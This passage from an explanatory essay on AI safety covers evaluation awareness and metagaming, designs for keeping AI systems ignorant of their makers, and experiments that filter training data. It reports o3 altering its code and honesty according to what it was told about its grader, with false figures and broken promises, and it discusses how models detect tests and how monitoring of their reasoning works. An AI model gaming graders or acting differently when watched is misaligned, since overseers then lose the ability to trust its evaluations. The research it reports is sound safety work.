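### Doubts about metagaming and evaluation awareness

Whether a model's reasoning counts as metagaming depends on what lies outside the scenario, and a prompt often doesn't settle that. Suppose two people send a model the same request to speed up a program. One plans to test the result and would like the model to anticipate the tests, while the other has no tests and would find it odd if the model mentioned any. Thinking about tests is part of the job in the first case and metagaming in the second. To work out which person sent the request, the model has to think about the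 prompt's author, who is outside the scenario in both cases. Part of the measured rise in metagaming might therefore be an ordinary effort to understand what the task requires.

Some apparent attention to graders may also be habit. A model that earned high scores by listing its precautions may keep listing them for a user who has asked it to stop. Such a habit doesn't depend on who is reading, so a model can have it without modeling the grader or its designers. Habit can't fully explain the behavior of o3's late checkpoint, whose code and honesty changed depending on what it was told about the grader.

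That result may apply only to tasks that look as though someone will score them. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they chose programming partly because they expected it to be strongest there. In ordinary use, OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding assistant, Codex, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples come from different models, and both count only reasoning that the models wrote down. No model showed awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

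Statements about being tested are also rare in open models. In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues gave six of them 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three outputs per prompt. Another language model scored each output from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (changed behaviour because of it). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and at most 0.2% explicitly stated this awareness or acted on it.

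These figures are compatible with the rise to 20.6% in o3, because the studies differ in almost every respect. The open models answered benchmark questions, while o3 faced long scenarios with a temptation built in. The scoring model was also told to choose the lower score when in doubt. In the larger version of Olmo 3, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% after training for reasoning. In the smaller version, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after the first stage of further training, then fell to 3.2% after training for reasoning, whereas in o3 it kept growing.

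A model that doesn't mention being tested may still represent it internally. In all six open models, the internal difference between "real user" and "AI evaluator" could be used to tell a chat message from a test question. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best point in the network, compared with 50% for guessing. Chat messages and test questions also differ in style, which may account for part of this result.

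Models were not much more likely to mention a test on prompts where the internal signal was stronger. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most of the models it was no higher than for a random direction in the network. But pushing the internal activity of four models towards "AI evaluator" increased the signs of evaluation awareness in the outputs of three of them. The distinction can therefore influence what a model writes, although in normal use these models hardly ever wrote about it.

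## Proposals to keep a system from learning who made it

The Lavaland robot stayed out of the lava because it had a model of its designer. But in o3, reasoning about the grader was sometimes accompanied by broken promises and false figures. Several researchers have concluded that a very capable system would be safer if it knew little about people, or nothing about itself. Their proposals, mostly from 2019 and 2020, differ in what they allow the system to know.

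### Reasons to leave people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant ask safety researchers to put more work into systems without *human models*, representations of what people want, approve of or do. (This is Ramana Kumar, who did not work on the grid-puzzle experiments.) They argue first that people can check such a system's work more reliably.

Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a city, and inspectors review the plan before anyone builds it. Half of the system's possible plans are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has information only about transport, a bad plan will pass inspection by luck, perhaps 10% of the time. An approved plan then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% chance of being good. If the system also has information about what inspectors like, its bad plans may look as convincing as its good ones. In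 that case, an approved plan has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before the inspection.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who practises on past papers instead of learning the subject. They concede that some of the problem remains even without human models. If developers reject flawed plans and revise the system each time, they will gradually select for plans that fool them. But developers revise a system far less often than training adjusts it, so this selection is weaker.

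The second reason concerns bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a puzzle-solving score, the system will be bad at puzzles, but reversing a score that represents human preferences could be much worse. OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale in 2019, when a code change reversed the sign of a reward based on human ratings. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the language model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the mistake when it was over.

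A good model of people also makes it easier to manipulate, threaten or hide things from them. Garrabrant later came to see a related point as the strongest. Overseers who can look inside a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones seems much harder.

### Three designs and what each may represent

The most restrictive design is *STEM AI*, proposed in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use *transparency tools* (methods for examining what a network computes) to check that it never considers anything outside those problems. Its proponent thought this might not be enough, because a model that thinks only about engineering could still design a second model that thinks about other things.

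The *self-unaware oracle*, proposed in 2019, would be allowed to know almost everything except that it exists. It would learn from the whole internet by predicting hidden parts of texts and videos, and so would know a great deal about people, AI companies and computers. But its world model would not label anything as "me" or "my output". People would use it by asking for predictions, such as the most likely story in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease within ten years, and could then try the treatment in the story.

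Its author replaced this design within the year. A system may need to know how it came to believe something, so removing all knowledge of itself could make it a worse predictor. The new version drops the ban on self-knowledge and relies instead on a training process in which developers fix all the data and its order in advance, and the system learns only by predicting hidden parts of that data.

| Design | Distribution model | Selection model | Designer model |
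|---|---|---|---|
| No human models | allowed | allowed if the rule reveals little about people | ruled out for human designers |
| STEM AI | allowed | only for rules that are part of the problems | ruled out |
| Self-unaware oracle | allowed | allowed unless the rule depends on the oracle's own output | allowed for other systems' designers, but not its own |
| Its replacement | allowed | allowed | allowed |

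The oracle could know that Maya trains coin-predicting networks and why she picks her coins, but it could not conclude that she had picked the coins in front of it. It also could not represent the opposite rule in the maze example, because that rule refers to the learner's own guess.

### Can anyone define or check self-unawareness?

The oracle proposal drew immediate objections, first to its definition. The author had given the example of any program that takes an input, performs a fixed calculation and returns an output. A critic pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent fits this description, although it represents its own actions, and the author withdrew the example. He also withdrew his claim that an ideal predictor searching through all possible programs would be self-unaware, because the search might select a program that does represent itself.

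More broadly, the critic complained that nobody can tell in advance whether a training method will produce a system that knows about itself. A good predictor might well learn that it affects the world, since knowing this usually helps in predicting the world. The author hoped to label every stored quantity as either "about the world" or "about this computer" and have a program verify that the two never mix. This would be feasible for software that people write by hand, but a trained network has no such labels, because training sets its weights and nobody assigns a meaning to each.

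A developer who wants to stop training before a system learns about itself needs to forecast when that will happen. Interpretability research has not yet met this need. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour comes from studying models whose behaviour had already changed.

The oracle's author himself described ways a predictor could learn about itself. If a computer takes slightly longer to read a 1 than a 0, a predictor with access to a clock can learn something about the machine it runs on. It could also learn from the news, for example if the papers report that the oracle helped cure cancer. When someone next asks about Alzheimer's disease, the most likely story may be that the same scientists ask their oracle again. The oracle would then be predicting itself in the third person, as it would predict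 anything else. The author suggested asking only for stories in which nobody has such an oracle.

One commenter doubted that self-knowledge was the right thing to remove, arguing that a system is dangerous if it chooses actions by their predicted consequences, whether or not it has a label for itself. Another pointed out that evolution has produced creatures that protect themselves, though evolution has no knowledge of what it is doing. The agents that learned to cooperate under population-based training are a small-scale example, since each consisted of a single number and so had no self-model. Removing a system's self-model would not protect it from selection that acts on many copies from outside.

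### Traces that people leave in tasks

Developers' choices may reveal something about them even if they say nothing about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

School algebra gives a simple example. Of the 441 equations of the form x² + bx + c = 0 in which b and c are whole numbers from −10 to 10, 76 (about 17%) have only whole-number solutions. Textbook authors prefer these because pupils can solve them by hand. A learner that sees ten of them in a row can be nearly certain that nobody drew them at random, since random choice would produce such a run about once in 43 million attempts.

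It is less clear what else the learner can conclude. It could model the distribution by noticing that the equations have whole-number solutions, which correctly predicts that the eleventh will too. It might also infer that somebody wanted pupils to be able to solve the equations by hand. That makes the same prediction and also explains why the solutions are whole numbers, but only a learner that already has the concept of a pupil could think of it.

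Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a sufficiently intelligent and fast thinker could learn about its makers from very little data, and that they would underestimate how much it had inferred. In the story, the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, and a very intelligent humanity decodes the changes as pictures from another universe. The pictures arrive years apart. In the intervals, people work out the other universe's physics, and then something about the beings who live there and are running humanity's universe as a simulation. Humanity eventually outwits these beings.

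Unlike a narrow system, the people in the story already know about messages, senders and motives, so "someone sent this" is a short hypothesis for them, as it was for the maze learner that had the concept of a person. They also have a reason to care who sent the pictures. A network trained only to predict the next picture would gain from identifying the sender only if the sender's habits helped predict that picture. The story therefore applies better to a general reasoner that happens to receive narrow data than to a network trained only on such data.

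### A chooser inside a general predictor

A stranger argument, which Paul Christiano set out in 2016, suggests that a general predictor could come to favour a chooser even if no person had chosen its data. It concerns the *universal prior*, an idealised way to predict any sequence. The predictor considers every possible computer program that could produce the sequence, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. The argument goes as follows:

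1. Some short programs simulate an entire universe from simple laws, and read the sequence off from some place in it.
2. In some of these simulated universes, intelligent beings evolve and survive for a very long time.
3. The beings may realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and that whatever they write in an easily described place in their own universe will count as a prediction.
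4. If they want influence over other universes, they can work out which sequences such predictors are likely to be working on, and write correct continuations. Their program then keeps its probability as the evidence comes in.
5. When a prediction matters enough, they write whatever serves their own ends.

This works only if the program with the beings is shorter than the ordinary explanation. It might be, because the beings care only about universes where someone builds a predictor and uses it to make important decisions. Restricting attention to those universes makes each remaining sequence easier to pick out. The figures below, in bits, are invented.

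| What the program must specify | Ordinary explanation | Explanation with beings |
|---|---|---|
| The beings' own universe, and where they write | 0 | 120 |
| The laws of the universe that the data comes from | 500 | 400 |
| The place in that universe where the data arises | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 670 |

Including the beings adds 120 bits to the program's length and removes 250, so the predictor would favour their program by 130 bits. If including them removed only 100, it would favour the ordinary explanation by 20. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the disagreement is about whether including the beings could remove more bits than it adds.

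The limit on the damage from a poor prior also applies here. Since the ordinary explanation is only 130 bits behind, the predictor's total log loss can exceed that of the ordinary explanation by at most 130 bits, however long the sequence. This limit offers little reassurance, because beings who choose when errors occur could concentrate the excess loss on one important prediction instead of spreading it evenly.

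The main reply is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Simulating a universe until life evolves, and then everything the living beings compute, takes an enormous number of steps. A predictor with limited computing time has to use shortcuts such as "dropped apples fall", which contain no civilisations. Neural networks don't search through programs by length either. Sceptics also doubt that the beings would bother to influence the predictions, or that many rival groups would agree on what to write.

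The proponent of STEM AI took the argument as a reason to think that a perfect predictor might be dangerous, but left open whether a realistic one would be. The argument has little force against a narrow system. A coin-predicting network with 20 memory cells is too small to model a universe, and nothing important depends on its predictions. The argument applies to systems that can represent almost any explanation for almost any data, as the self-unaware oracle was supposed to do.

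A more practical version of this concern is that predicting people may require something that works like a person. Kumar and Garrabrant mention that a system trained to predict human preferences well is more likely to contain parts that behave as agents, though they think the increase in risk is small.

### Oversight as a source of information

A system can learn about people most directly through reward. As o3's training showed, a system can score higher by modelling its grader. For a system that proves theorems, the grader can be a proof checker, a short program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Learning everything about this program would teach the system logic.

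Garrabrant discussed this with another safety researcher, who granted that avoiding human models could make a system safer but thought the drawbacks were too great. They distinguished feedback on results from feedback on the system's reasoning. Feedback on results can be almost free of information about people, since whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on who looks at it. But feedback on reasoning depends on what the overseers find clear, sensible or suspicious, so a system that learns to satisfy it learns about the overseers.

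The researcher guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people by ten for a system that does physics, though he stressed that he had made the number up. For a system that does marketing, it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already involves a lot of information about people. He thought that how much a system models people usually depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback.

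This leaves developers with a choice between two risks. Supervising the system's reasoning teaches it about the developers, but if they reward only results, it may learn about them anyway through a kind of reasoning that nobody understands. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is greater, but he argued that they are different enough to justify work on both. The other researcher preferred supervision, partly because he was more hopeful that overseers could detect manipulation.

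He also doubted that a system could remain ignorant no matter how capable it became. He was fairly comfortable with a STEM system somewhat more capable than people, because deceiving people takes knowledge of them. But a vastly more capable system with goals of its own might want more computers or energy, which would give it a reason to find out who controls them. It could then learn about people quickly, even if its training had included nothing about them.

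### When ignorance can last

The best argument that a system could stay ignorant of who made it starts from the result about Maya and Tom, that training on fixed, independent tasks never pushes a network to represent the reasons behind them.

The replacement for the self-unaware oracle depends on a similar argument about prediction. After each mistake, training changes the weights so that the system would have predicted that piece of data better. It never rewards the system for making later data easier to predict, because the developers have already fixed that data. A system that happened to acquire a preference for easy data would be as likely to lose it as to keep it. The author later became less sure of this argument and then lost enthusiasm for the whole approach.

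Limited capacity also helps, because a small network that needs all its capacity for the task would lose accuracy by storing a planner and a set of possible goals. This protection weakens as networks grow, since even the small coin-tossing networks seem to have stored more than they needed.

Developers can also generate the training data themselves, as TabPFN's makers did with artificial tables. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in computer-generated worlds to be much less likely to acquire models of humans than one trained on human text and video. One commenter replied that human interests shape almost every concept engineers use, with quantum field theory perhaps the only exception. This sets the standard too high, because the aim is to prevent manipulation and undetectable flattery, and learning a human concept such as the rules of Go doesn't bring a system closer to either.

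Go shows that generated data also has limits. A program that learns by playing against copies of itself must predict an opponent that is trying to win, so it acquires a planner. In the maze example, the planner took by far the most bits of any part of the designer model. If such a program later received human feedback, it might need only a few more bits to represent a designer. Until then, its training does not reward applying the planner to anything outside the board.

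### What filtered models did not relearn

Language models can't avoid human text, but developers can remove particular subjects from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest.

Their filter worked in two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. In the second, a small language model judged the content of the flagged documents. The strongest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

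The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that they had to answer without seeing a list of options.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

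The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer using a particular paper's summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and the summary.

A system that is supposed not to know its makers has a serious weakness if it can learn about them while working. A filtered model may start with no knowledge of how its company tests models, but a single document in its working files could supply that knowledge, and the model would still be able to draw conclusions from it.

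The experiment may also be a poor guide to which facts about designers filtering could keep out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as rudeness. They suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge. Other researchers found that filtering rude or harmful text didn't reliably make models more robust, and sometimes made them less so. The name of a safety organisation and the design of its tests are precise knowledge. But the idea that whoever sets a task wants something from it appears throughout human writing, including school stories, job adverts and recipe books, so no filter could remove it without removing most of that writing.

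O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. Their models were small by current standards, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Rathi and Radford have since filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this removed the unwanted ability while harming other abilities less than document filtering did, and it worked better on larger models, across a hundredfold range of sizes.

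### Removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied a similar filter to text about AI. They removed general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, but kept basic knowledge of AI. The filter removed 9.3% of the main training data, which they replaced with more copies of what was left.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 invented dilemmas for an AI assistant, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable choice. In one, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model picked the unacceptable choice before any training as an assistant. The researchers had written example documents for the first set of questions but not for the second.

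| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% invented documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% invented documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and the examples kept their advantage after the usual training as an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was never trained on a description of an AI system in such a dilemma, whereas many of the added documents describe one that considers the wrong choice and rejects it. As in Lavaland, giving the system the right information protected better than keeping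 it ignorant.

This experiment measures choices, so it can't show whether the filtered model represents its own developers. The questions also put back some of the information the filter removed, because each one identifies the model as an AI and describes the people who oversee it. The dilemmas take a single turn, and models of this size can't carry out long tasks.

Tice and colleagues still recommend considering a narrower filter, alongside good examples, for text that describes in detail how companies monitor a model's written reasoning. Such text could help the model detect when someone is reading. They did not test how well a model trained without it detects tests. The filter would resemble the biology filter, because the descriptions are precise and make up little of the training text. If it worked, the model could still reason about graders in general but would have less information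 about what these particular graders check.

### Conditions for staying at the first level

Together, these arguments and experiments suggest when a system that starts with only a distribution model will keep it:

1. *The tasks don't respond to the learner.* Developers fix them in advance or draw them independently, and they don't pick among many trained copies by a score that rewards influence over the tasks.
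2. *The grader is a fixed mechanism that scores results.* Nobody adjusts it in response to the system or gives feedback on the system's reasoning.
3. *Examples are plentiful, and the distribution stays the same in use.* The system can then learn frequencies directly and has no need to ask why they are as they are.
4. *Neither the training data nor the prompts describe people.* A designer model then has to start from nothing.
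5. *The system has little spare capacity.* It can't cheaply store a planner that its tasks don't call for.

If the first three conditions hold exactly, modelling a designer can't improve the system's score. The last two make it unlikely that the system will acquire such a model by accident. The first two matter most, because if they fail, the system can score higher by modelling whatever responds to it. If only the fourth fails, the system has the means to model a designer but isn't rewarded for doing so.

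Widening the domain removes these conditions one after another:

| Domain | Conditions that become hard to keep |
|---|---|
| Coin sequences from a program | none |
| Protein shapes from a fixed database | 3, because biologists have mostly studied proteins that suit their methods and will ask about others |
| Mathematics problems that people wrote, with a proof checker as grader | 3 and 4, because the problems carry traces of their authors and new authors have other tastes |
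| Open-ended physics research | 2, 3, 4 and 5, because no program can judge a new theory and the work takes a large system |
| A transport network for a real city | all five, because passengers and officials react to the plans |

Developers can postpone some of these losses. They could split physics research into calculations that a program can check and let people decide what to calculate next. But those people would choose each calculation after seeing the previous answers, so the tasks would still depend on what the system did, though they would change more slowly than in the driving simulator. Developers could prevent this by planning all the calculations in advance, but then nobody could follow up a surprising result. Planning in advance wouldn't work for the transport network, because a good plan has to account for how passengers respond to it.
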